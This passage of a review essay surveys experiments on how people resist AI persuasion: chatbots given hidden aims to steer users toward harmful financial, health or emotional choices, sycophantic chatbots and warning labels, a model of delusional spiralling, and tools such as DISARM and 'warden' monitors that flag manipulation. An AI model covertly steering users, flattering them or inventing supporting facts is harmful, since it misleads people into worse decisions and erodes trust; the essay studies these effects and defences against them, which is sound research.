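The 61.4 percent figure for harmful shifts includes moves from one harmful option to another as well as moves away from the good option. Harmful shifts were also common with the neutral agent, which suggests that some had little to do with manipulation. Even so, the differences between the agents are large. People switched to the good option in 31.7 percent of financial decisions with the neutral agent, compared with about 5 percent with either manipulative agent.

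In the emotional decisions, the manipulative agents made a bad option look better but hardly lowered people's opinion of the good one. They also withheld the help that raised the good option's rating by a point in the neutral group. A user would find this kind of harm hard to notice, because they wouldn't know what advice they had missed.

Adding the list of tactics made no significant difference to people's choices in either kind of decision. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. But even the agent without the list had instructions to work out the user's beliefs and emotions, and to consider the weaknesses that went with their personality, before choosing a strategy. The result therefore shows that a list of tactics adds little when a model is already looking for weak points, and a model given only a sales target might do less harm.

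Few people realised that the agent had a hidden aim. When the researchers asked for general impressions, 13 percent of those who had discussed money with the hidden-aim agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29 percent of those whose agent also had the list of tactics. Among people who discussed emotional decisions, fewer than 10 percent in either group did. Others may have had suspicions they didn't mention, since nobody asked them directly. But at least three-quarters of the people in every group described their agent as helpful.

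### What people knew, stood to lose and could check

Bad advice seems to have done more damage in Sabour's experiment, where the hidden aim raised the rate of harmful shifts by about 30 percentage points, than in the quiz, where Claude's bad advice lowered accuracy by 15 points. The gap means little by itself because the two figures measure different things, but the experiments also differed in several ways that could affect resistance.

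The quiz takers had a mild warning and a small chance of winning £10. Sabour's participants had no warning and were choosing for an imaginary user, so they lost nothing by choosing badly. The top tenth received a bonus of about £2 for good conversation and prompt completion, not for good decisions.

Neither group could look up the answer. The quiz takers could compare an argument with what they already knew, at least on the trivia. Sabour's shoppers were choosing among invented products with no brand names, so they had only the descriptions to go on. They could have noticed that an option exceeded the budget, because both figures were on the screen, but they had no independent way to judge whether a pre-order with few reviews was a bargain.

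The emotional decisions fall in between, since most adults know something about arguments with friends. People chose the good option and stuck with it in 29.9 percent of emotional decisions, compared with 12.6 percent of financial ones. Sabour and colleagues suggest that people trust their intuition about feelings and defer to a machine about money. A simpler explanation, based on the ratings, is that people liked the good emotional option more to begin with, so the chatbot had less doubt to exploit.

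*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which the AI's advice was usually wrong. Just having access to the advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to say they didn't know. When no money was at stake, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it, but got fewer right and felt more confident. Paying people for accuracy reduced the effect, but much of it remained. The payments were small, so people might be much more careful with their own savings.

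### Hidden aims in newer models

Developers have since replaced both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the largest test of a newer model. It studied Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a choice between two food supplements.

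All participants received one-sided information. A third turned over cards that favoured one option, and the rest talked to Gemini, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. In half of these conversations, the instructions also called for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other half, they prohibited deceiving people or inventing misinformation. The experiments therefore measure how much more a chatbot can influence people than one-sided cards can.

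Gemini's effects depended heavily on the subject. They were strongest on investments, where it outdid the cards at strengthening people's beliefs, reversing them and getting people to stake their bonus on the strategy they had chosen. On public policy, it changed more beliefs than the cards did and persuaded more people to sign a petition, but it did not significantly increase donations. It did worst on health, where it was less effective than the cards at strengthening beliefs when it wasn't instructed to manipulate. With or without that instruction, it did not significantly increase the number of people willing to give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

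People may be more careful about their health than about their investments, but the weak results on health could instead reflect the cards or the chatbot. The health cards took the form of reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

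Explicit instructions to manipulate again made surprisingly little difference to how persuasive the AI was. In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative tactic with those instructions and 8.8 percent without them, yet the two versions were about equally persuasive. This supports Sabour's finding with a newer model and a far larger sample. However, the instructions did help Gemini strengthen people's beliefs about investments and reverse their beliefs about supplements.

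Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired. Conversations that included them tended to produce less change, while those in which the chatbot disparaged other people or cast doubt on the user's surroundings tended to produce more. However, Akbulut and colleagues did not assign these tactics at random, so the chatbot may have appealed to fear because the user was already resisting.

Indian participants differed from British and American participants in most comparisons. On policy and health, they were more willing to sign petitions, seek advice or commit money, but the conversations strengthened their beliefs less. Most research on AI persuasion uses British and American volunteers, so its estimates of how well people resist may not apply elsewhere.

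Another 2026 experiment, *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues), had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for advice on an ordinary question of their choice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. In some conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden commercial or other harmful incentive. The researchers scored the transcripts with four automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasiveness, and the scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved. Shen and colleagues counted movement in either direction, so the tactics could still have affected which way beliefs moved. A smaller repeat with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced almost identical shifts in belief.

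Later models with hidden aims can therefore still sway people, and using obvious tactics still adds little to the effect. If this is right, someone who watches only for guilt trips and false urgency will miss much of what could mislead them.

### When experience with a chatbot helps

The quiz takers' growing wariness of Claude suggests that people can learn from experience which advisers to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this directly in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. On the first four, the adviser argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers wanted to see how much people would trust it on the fifth.

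When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned whether to trust an adviser. They followed a consistently right adviser 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, they didn't learn to tell the two apart. The wrong adviser persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the right one 38 percent, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

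This seems to contradict the quiz, in which people grew more resistant to Claude's wrong arguments. The difficulty of the questions probably explains the difference. Quiz takers working alone got 70 percent right, so they could often tell when their partner was wrong. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia has reason to distrust an adviser who argues for Sydney. Jones and colleagues chose questions on which people in a trial run scored 47 percent, about what they would get by guessing, so their participants probably had little basis for spotting wrong answers and judging the adviser by them.

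Experience protects people only when they find out about the mistakes. When a navigation app sends a driver down a dead end, the driver finds out within minutes. Someone who gets bad pension advice from a chatbot may not find out for thirty years, and someone it misleads about a trade policy may never find out.

A good record can also make people easier to mislead. In the first experiment, which did provide feedback, advisers that had been right four times then argued for a false answer with 24 of the participants, and moved their confidence towards it by about 46 points on average. The group was small, but the same could happen with a chatbot that gives excellent advice about recipes and spreadsheets for months before its operator uses it to sell something.

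However, participants relied heavily on the AI from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In another of the experiments, they followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent, and a good record helped the AI more than it helped the humans.

### Confidence, distrust and strong opinions

Confidence in their own answers helped people in some of these experiments. Jones and colleagues found that true arguments were more persuasive than false ones only among people who were already very confident. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people using a chatbot to search for information. When the chatbot gave a wrong answer, people with more confidence and a better understanding of chatbots were more likely to reach the correct one, while those who trusted chatbots more, or were more familiar with them, were less likely to.

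But when the chatbot's answer was correct, people who trusted it more were more accurate. Distrust therefore had a drawback, as it did in the experiment on economic misconceptions.

Sabour's experiment offers little support for any of these patterns. Neither confidence nor familiarity with the topic significantly predicted who shifted towards harmful options, and the link with trust in AI was weak enough to be chance. People with lower self-esteem tended to make worse financial decisions, and those with a stronger tendency to honour obligations tended to make better emotional ones. But the researchers tested 27 personal and situational factors for each kind of decision, and two or three of the 54 results could be expected to be significant by chance alone. With only 233 participants, the experiment could also easily have missed real differences between people.

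Holding a strong opinion is different from being confident about a fact. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians talk to one of four models once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety over mathematics. People who were highly convinced of their original position seldom became much less convinced. Trust in language models was the strongest predictor of how much people said the conversations had changed their views.

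The title claims more than the experiment can show. The experiment had no control group, and participants rated their own change of opinion. The researchers asked about conviction only after each conversation, so they would have missed any loss of conviction during the first one. People who tend to give high ratings would also score high on both trust and opinion change, which could partly explain the link between them. People's convictions did stay stable through 40 exchanges with a chatbot, which is still informative.

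The studies differ on people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Jones and colleagues found that these people were the best at resisting persuasion, while Carrillo and colleagues found that they reported changing their opinions more. Both findings could be true, because thinking harder about a physics question helps people find the flaw in a wrong answer, but on climate policy it may turn up good reasons to reconsider. A study could test this by giving the same people sound and unsound arguments on both kinds of subject.

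## Why warnings fail against chatbots that flatter

Most of the chatbots in these experiments tried to move people away from their existing views. Many chatbots instead show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter users whether or not it is warranted. Suppose a man quarrels with his brother about money, leaves him off the guest list for his wedding, and later asks a chatbot whether that was wrong. A sycophantic chatbot tells him that his decision was reasonable and that he deserved a day without tension. He will probably enjoy the reply, and he has nothing to resist because he has heard no case against his own view.

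*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models affirmed people's actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict.

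*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that even without special instructions, an assistant frequently agreed with users and validated them. Participants trusted it more than a version instructed to put accuracy first and hold its position under pressure. That version was also told to skip unnecessary praise, so people may have disliked its tone as much as its independence.

Sycophancy does not always mislead people. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary model was measurably sycophantic, but its advice still made different people's choices more alike and, where there was a right answer, more accurate. When the model was made more sycophantic, people's choices converged less. Useful information can apparently outweigh a good deal of flattery. A family quarrel is a harder case, because the chatbot has only the user's account.

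### Labels on a chatbot that takes the user's side

Lawmakers have considered requiring chatbots to carry warnings, especially to protect children. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning helps adults resist flattery. They recruited 2,800 people and analysed the answers of 2,610. All had been in a dispute similar to one of four the researchers described, such as one over excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business.

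Each participant discussed their own dispute with GPT-4o for eight turns. The model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and not to suggest doing anything, such as apologising, unless the user asked about it. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the chat window:

- no label
- a banner stating "This chatbot is AI, not human"
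- a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the same sycophancy warning, with a sentence adding that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being

Afterwards, people rated the chatbot, how much they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. The table shows how each labelled group differed from the unlabelled one, in standard deviations. A dash means the difference was not significant.

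| Outcome | AI label | Sycophancy warning | Sycophancy warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | – | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | – | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | – | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived quality of its replies | – | – | −0.14 |
| Likelihood of using it again | – | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
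| Willingness to make amends | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The plain AI label again had no detectable effect. Both sycophancy warnings somewhat lowered people's opinion of the chatbot, but neither significantly changed how they judged their own behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its influence, and so could give a false sense of protection.

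The contrast is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and the feeling of being in the right by 0.08 or 0.09. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but that does not show that the effects differ, and they are almost the same size. Before the experiment, the researchers chose 0.15 as the smallest effect of interest. The 95% confidence intervals for feeling in the right include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so a reduction large enough to matter remains possible.

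The evidence on willingness to make amends is stronger, at least for the more severe warning, whose interval excludes any improvement greater than 0.09. The shorter warning could have raised willingness by up to 0.17.

The experiment also can't show how much the flattery influenced people, or what share of that influence a warning removed, because everyone talked to a flattering chatbot and rated their own behaviour only afterwards. If the flattery had raised people's feeling of being in the right by 0.2 standard deviations, for example, a reduction of 0.09 would have removed almost half of its influence.

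Other work is consistent with the paper's conclusion. *Individual-level interventions against sycophantic AI reduce its appeal but not its persuasiveness* (Ye, Kraut and Rathje, 2026) reports a similar split for measures aimed at users instead of the model. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite Marvel and Ju's study of political discussions, in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produces. Warnings about flattery therefore probably do little to reduce its influence, though this experiment could not rule out a modest effect.

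Reducing a chatbot's appeal could still be worthwhile. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes an earlier study by Rathje and colleagues, in which people enjoyed sycophantic chatbots because they felt validated. Someone who trusts such a chatbot less may use it less often, and so hear less flattery overall. But Ibrahim's participants only said how likely they were to come back, and nobody checked whether they did.

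### What a warning does for a perfectly rational user

In "delusional spiralling", long conversations with a chatbot leave people dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe within weeks that he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Transcripts show that both men kept spiralling even after they suspected their chatbots of sycophancy. People might ignore warnings about flattery because they are careless or vain. To see whether that explains the spiralling, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* whether someone who reasoned perfectly would do any better.

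The researchers simulated conversations about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation, the true answer is that they are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70 percent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of being reassuring and a 2/5 chance of being alarming. If vaccines were dangerous, these chances would be reversed.
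3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

The chatbot's sycophancy rate is the share of its replies that are sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of 50 to 70 percent for leading models in 2025. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate they tested and counted how many ever made the user at least 99 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous.

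The first kind of user is naive. She reasons perfectly but assumes the chatbot is impartial. She starts with odds of 1 to 1 that vaccines are dangerous, and needs odds of 99 to 1 to be 99 percent sure. An alarming fact has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so hearing one multiplies her odds by 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5. A reassuring fact divides them by 1.5. If she has heard 11 more alarming facts than reassuring ones, her odds are 1.5¹¹, or about 86 to 1. With 12 more, they are about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99 percent sure.

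An impartial chatbot rarely takes her that far, because the facts favour safety by three to two. The chance that alarming facts will ever outnumber reassuring ones by 12 is less than 0.8 percent. Sycophancy raises the risk because an alarming reply makes her more likely to voice fear in the next round, which brings more alarming replies. Even a sycophancy rate of 10 percent produced significantly more false certainty than an impartial chatbot. When every reply was sycophantic, half the conversations ended in false certainty, because the chatbot amplified whichever opinion she happened to state first.

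Forcing the chatbot to tell the truth reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. If the chatbot has two facts, each with a 40 percent chance of being alarming, an impartial chatbot would report an alarming one 40 percent of the time. When the user voices fear, a truthful sycophant can report an alarming fact unless both are reassuring, which is 1 − (3/5)² = 64 percent of the time. These true reports still mislead a naive user, who assumes the chatbot chose them impartially.

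The second kind of user, the informed user, knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies. Suppose first that she is certain this chatbot always picks a true fact that agrees with her if it has one. When she voices fear and hears an alarming fact, she learns only that at least one of the two facts was alarming. The chance of that is 0.84 if vaccines are dangerous and 0.64 if they are safe, so her odds of danger rise by a factor of 0.84 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.31. If she hears a reassuring fact, she learns that neither fact was alarming. The chance of that is 0.16 if vaccines are dangerous and 0.36 if they are safe, so her odds of danger fall to about 0.44 of what they were.

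| Reply to a user who voices fear | How often, if vaccines are safe | Naive user multiplies her odds of danger by | Informed user multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming fact | 64% | 1.5 | 1.31 |
| Reassuring fact | 36% | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The informed user would need 17 alarming facts in a row to become more than 99 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, and one reassuring fact would undo about three of them. Suppose both users voiced fear for 100 rounds and heard the same true statements, 64 alarming and 36 reassuring. The naive user would end up with odds of about 85,000 to 1 that vaccines are dangerous, and the informed user with odds of about 130,000 to 1 that they are safe.

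Chandra's informed user has a harder task, because she doesn't know how sycophantic her chatbot is. She starts by treating every sycophancy rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely and learns from the chatbot's replies. When the chatbot invented facts, false certainty was much rarer than for the naive user, but at sycophancy rates from 10 to 50 percent it was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates it became rarer, because she could soon tell that the chatbot agreed with everything she said. A truthful sycophant was more dangerous to her than one that invented facts, probably because sycophancy is harder to detect when the chatbot only selects which truths to tell.

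Chandra and colleagues correctly conclude that informing users is not a complete cure, but the remaining risk is small in absolute terms. Suppose vaccines are dangerous in 99 conversations and safe in another 99. If the user's model of the chatbot is correct, then when she becomes 99 percent sure of danger, she must on average be right at least 99 times for every time she is wrong. She can rightly become that sure in at most 99 conversations, so she can wrongly become that sure in at most about one of the other 99, however long the conversations last.

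This limit of about 1 percent is an average over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible, so the risk from a particular chatbot could be higher. But even if the whole risk came from half the range of rates, the average within that half would be only about 2 percent, while the naive user's risk can be as high as 50 percent. So being informed removes most of the danger for a perfect reasoner, though even a 0.1 percent risk would affect a million people in a billion.

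People who read a warning label know much less than Chandra's informed user, who knows how many facts the chatbot chose from, how often each kind occurs and exactly how the chatbot selects them. They learn only that the chatbot may agree with them when they are wrong. They could believe the label completely and still not know whether to treat a supportive reply as worth 1.5, 1.31 or nothing.

In the model, trusting the chatbot less is also the same as being less influenced by it. A user who decides its replies are unreliable automatically gives them less weight. If Ibrahim's participants really did lose trust without becoming any less sure of themselves, the model cannot describe what happened.

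### Why warnings work better against opposition

Warnings appear to work better against chatbots that argue for a political position than against chatbots that flatter. The intent disclosure that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested reduced persuasion by 0.25 standard deviations, or roughly half. The largest reduction consistent with Ibrahim's results is 0.20 in how much people felt they were in the right, and the best estimate is less than half of that. This comparison is only rough because the studies measured different outcomes.

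Warnings may fail against chatbots that flatter because warnings work by making people argue back, and people seldom argue with someone who agrees with them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data provide a partial test of this, because their chatbot had instructions to make people who already supported the policy agree even more.

The strongest supporters did argue back less, scoring about two points lower than the strongest opponents on the seven-point scale of counterarguing. But the disclosure seems to have made supporters argue more too. Compared with no notice, the estimates imply a rise of about 0.5 points among the strongest supporters and 0.8 among the strongest opponents, and the difference between the two increases was not significant. The simplest form of the explanation therefore fails, because people can evidently find fault with a chatbot on their own side when they have been told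 what it is trying to do.

A weaker version of the claim could still be true. The margin of error is wide enough that the disclosure might have raised counterarguing by a whole point more among strong opponents than among strong supporters. The disclosure did lead supporters to counterargue more, but the researchers did not compare attitude change between the two groups. Orchinik and Rand's study can't provide that comparison, because its chatbot mostly argued against people's starting views.

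Agreeing about a policy is also different from flattery. A supporter of rail nationalisation can easily reject a weak argument for it, because they can still support the policy without it. To reject the flattery, the man who left out his brother would have to conclude that he had treated his brother badly.

This suggests a better explanation for the difference. In the political experiments, warned people could resist by holding on to their own opinions, which most were probably inclined to do anyway. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, warnings even protected mistaken opinions this way. But a flattering chatbot agrees with the user's own opinion. If the man ignores the chatbot completely, he goes back to what he thought before, which was probably that he had done nothing very wrong.

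People who discount a chatbot's flattery also still don't learn what it left out. An exploratory analysis in the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or to consider their point of view. A warning might lead the man to doubt that he was "entitled to a day without tension", but it would not tell him how his brother felt on hearing about the wedding from a cousin. By contrast, someone who distrusts a political chatbot can often think of the other side's arguments, because they have heard them before.

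Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through feelings rather than through judgements about the chatbot's reliability. Their warnings did not significantly reduce how understood, validated and cared for people felt. They also cite Chan and Sengupta's finding that flattery can keep influencing people who recognise it as insincere. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not vary feelings separately from trust, so it cannot confirm that feelings were responsible.

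People may also believe a warning without applying it to themselves. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. Half said they noticed no difference, but in interviews many people described one and put it down to their own knowledge or the way they had phrased their questions. Those who recognised signs of sycophancy did not mention that it had affected their work. Similarly, the man with the brother may accept that chatbots flatter people and still think this one was right about him. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a label could make people rely on the system more, because they feel they understand it.

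The wording of the warnings also differed. The political disclosure described what that particular chatbot would do, whereas Ibrahim's banners warned only that the chatbot "may" agree. An equivalent disclosure, "This chatbot has been instructed to tell you that you were right", would have been true and might have worked better. But cautious wording can't be the whole explanation, because Orchinik and Rand's general warning was also about what chatbots can do and still reduced persuasion by a few points.

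To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to vary both the chatbot's stance and the warning. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) has already compared chatbots that agree, stay neutral and challenge the user. Researchers could give each of these a specific warning, a general one or none, and ask people about their dispute before and after the conversation. If warnings reduced the influence of the challenging chatbot but not the agreeable one, the direction of the influence would explain the difference, not the subject or the wording.

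Until then, changing the chatbot looks more promising than warning people about it. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it could offer several perspectives, or ask questions that help users reason through a situation before it takes a side. Users may not welcome this, because the more independent assistant in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* was also less trusted. But that study changed warmth and agreement together, so a kind chatbot that still disagrees might be trusted more. It could sympathise with the man about the quarrel and then ask how his brother would describe it.

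## Critical-thinking prompts, training and tools that point out tactics

The man who left his brother off the guest list could also get help from outside the chatbot. A note beside the chat window could prompt him to consider how his brother would tell the story. A short course could have taught him beforehand how chatbots flatter people. A second program could point out flattery during the conversation. Each goes further than a one-off warning because it gives him a way to respond to the influence or shows him where it is.

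### Prompts to think critically

Critical-thinking prompts ask people to consider the other side, check a claim or explain their reasoning, so that they come up with counterarguments. Some decision software uses a stronger version called cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can go on, for example by having them commit to an answer before they see the computer's. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Watchdog* that cognitive forcing has made people rely less on bad AI advice in one-off decisions, though not always. In a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence in psychiatry, three such measures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced.

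Very few experiments have randomly assigned critical-thinking prompts to people talking with a persuasive chatbot. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) uses a suitable method, but it tests preparation for a discussion with other people, not resistance to a chatbot. Some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that questioned their reasoning. Others answered written questions about their current view, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. A control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed a policy with two other people.

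In the closest test, an experiment by Poonsiriwong's team, 150 Americans used GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The team instructed the model to use a manipulative tactic in ten of its 28 replies: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in an unrequested topic or encouraging something harmful. For example, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, which it described in one plain sentence. After each tactic, participants chose whether to follow the suggestion. They could also flag any message they thought was manipulative.

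A separate model checked every reply for these tactics. For two of the groups, when the model detected one, an animated dog beside the chat barked, named the suspected tactic and displayed a question inviting the user to reconsider the exchange. One group could dismiss the question, while the other had to type an answer before continuing. Two more groups received no alerts but read a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. Each group had 30 people.

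| Help | Manipulative messages flagged | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Alerts with an optional question | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Alerts with a compulsory answer | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Alerts with an optional question led people to follow a smaller share of steered suggestions, a drop of 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 28, as implied by the published averages and spreads). No other group differed significantly from the control group. Of the people with the optional question, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those without help.

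Yet these people flagged hardly any more messages than the control group and did not report greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate. That is plausible, but flagging was a poor test of recognition in the groups with alerts, because the dog had already named the tactic and people may have seen no reason to report it themselves.

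Requiring an answer seems to have made the alerts less effective, though the difference between 53.7 and 63.0 percent could easily be due to chance. Fatigue may be one reason. The detector's error rates imply about 13 alerts in 28 replies, so people in this group had to explain themselves after almost every second reply. A single well-timed question might work better.

The experiment can't show how much the critical thinking helped, because each alert combined a bark, the name of a tactic and a question. Following a suggestion was also not always a mistake, since a chatbot that has just flattered someone may still recommend a good museum. The hotel result is the most convincing because one option was clearly worse. The researchers measured choices, not opinions, so it is unclear whether such prompts reduce attitude change.

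Ekşi's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *Can AI Make a "Thinking Partner" for Young Adults*, measured opinion change, but only in 159 users simulated by a language model. A chatbot that asked probing questions moved their opinions on climate action about as much as one that gave balanced information. Ekşi presents this as a trial run for a study of people, and it is not evidence of how people would respond.

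### Training and inoculation

The best-known training against persuasion is inoculation, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in 1961. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) explains that he modelled it on vaccination. People meet a weakened version of an argument to build defences against the full-strength one. According to *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation*, inoculation has two ingredients, a sense of threat and a refutation prepared in advance. Later researchers applied the idea to tactics as well as arguments. For example, a lesson on flattery might show learners three replies to someone who had snubbed a friend, ask them which one was flattering, and have them write down what it left out.

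Most of the evidence comes from adverts, news and social media posts. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation improved people's ability to tell reliable information from unreliable without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies with 7,286 people, in which training against emotional manipulation made people better at identifying the tactic, but better at telling true from false only when they were also prompted to think about accuracy. Learning to spot tactics may therefore be most useful when people are also reminded to check the facts.

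Manipulation is harder to spot in a conversation than in a post because a chatbot mixes manipulative replies with useful ones while the person is busy with something else. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, people who had read the briefing flagged the most tactics and followed steered suggestions about 12 points less often than the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the second came close. The experiment had only 30 people per group, so the results are consistent with the briefing being as effective as the alerts or having no effect.

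In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model going through its training. Across three scenarios, they were less susceptible to a persuasive AI than people who had watched a video about the history of AI. They also learned more about AI, but neither this knowledge nor their trust in AI predicted who resisted, so it is unclear why the training helped. The training did not significantly change their trust in AI, which suggests that resistance doesn't have to come from general suspicion.

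The evidence for training about voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri is much weaker. Markus, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions*, tried two online courses of about 25 minutes on 36 and 34 students. One explained why people treat machines as human and how this can lead people to trust them too much. The other covered tactics, such as using praise and questions to keep someone talking, and ways to resist them.

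Students filled in the same questionnaire just before and just after their course. After either course, they reported understanding persuasion better and trusting voice assistants less. The course on tactics also raised their confidence that they could recognise attempts to persuade them, from 3.00 to 3.44 out of 5. But neither course made them more confident that they could avoid being influenced, and the course on human-like machines lowered this confidence from 3.42 to 3.00.

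Markus and colleagues suggest that students may have realised how hard such influence is to avoid. If so, the loss of confidence could be a good thing. But nobody in the studies had to spot a real tactic or make a decision, so we can't tell whether the students got better at either. There was also no control group, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice in half an hour, just after reading what the researchers hoped they would learn.

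### Tools that comment during the conversation

A tool that comments on each reply doesn't depend on people remembering a lesson. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested one called DISARM with 488 Americans. Participants asked Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for advice on a subject such as managing their money. The model had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as taking large financial risks.

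About half the participants had an ordinary chat. The others saw a notice after the third reply stating that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure in the latest message. After a short tutorial, they saw a tag beneath each manipulative reply, including earlier ones, that described the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. If they clicked on a reply, DISARM highlighted the relevant words, named the tactic, and explained how it might affect them and what hidden aim it might serve. They could also open a running summary of the conversation.

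People's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the harmful view without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). Smith and colleagues call this a 78 percent reduction, but some of the movement in both groups was probably regression to the mean, because the software offered people topics they had rated low. This makes the percentage less reliable but doesn't undermine the difference between the groups.

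The experiment measured beliefs and intentions, not decisions. People with DISARM rated the advice as more biased (5.55 out of 7, compared with 4.30) and were about half a standard deviation less inclined to act on it. Even so, they just carried on with the conversation in 40.5 percent of their messages, while they disputed the content in 28.4 percent and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6 percent. Those who went along with the chatbot more often also changed their views more, but they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

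Two features of the experiment make it hard to predict how well DISARM would work elsewhere. No group saw only the opening notice, so that single specific warning might have worked almost as well without the tags and explanations. The tags also came from a record that a real manipulator would not provide, because the chatbot had to choose and record its tactic before writing each reply. When the researchers asked another language model to identify tactics from the text alone, its labels barely matched those of two human readers, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two humans agreed only moderately with each other.

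In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a tool whose only input was the conversation. Each of 120 people made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, where to invest, which business plan to pitch and which files to let a coding assistant open. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. Some participants also had a "warden", an older and weaker model that monitored the conversation and sent them private notes when it detected possible manipulation. The notes explained the concern and recommended a response, which participants could ignore.

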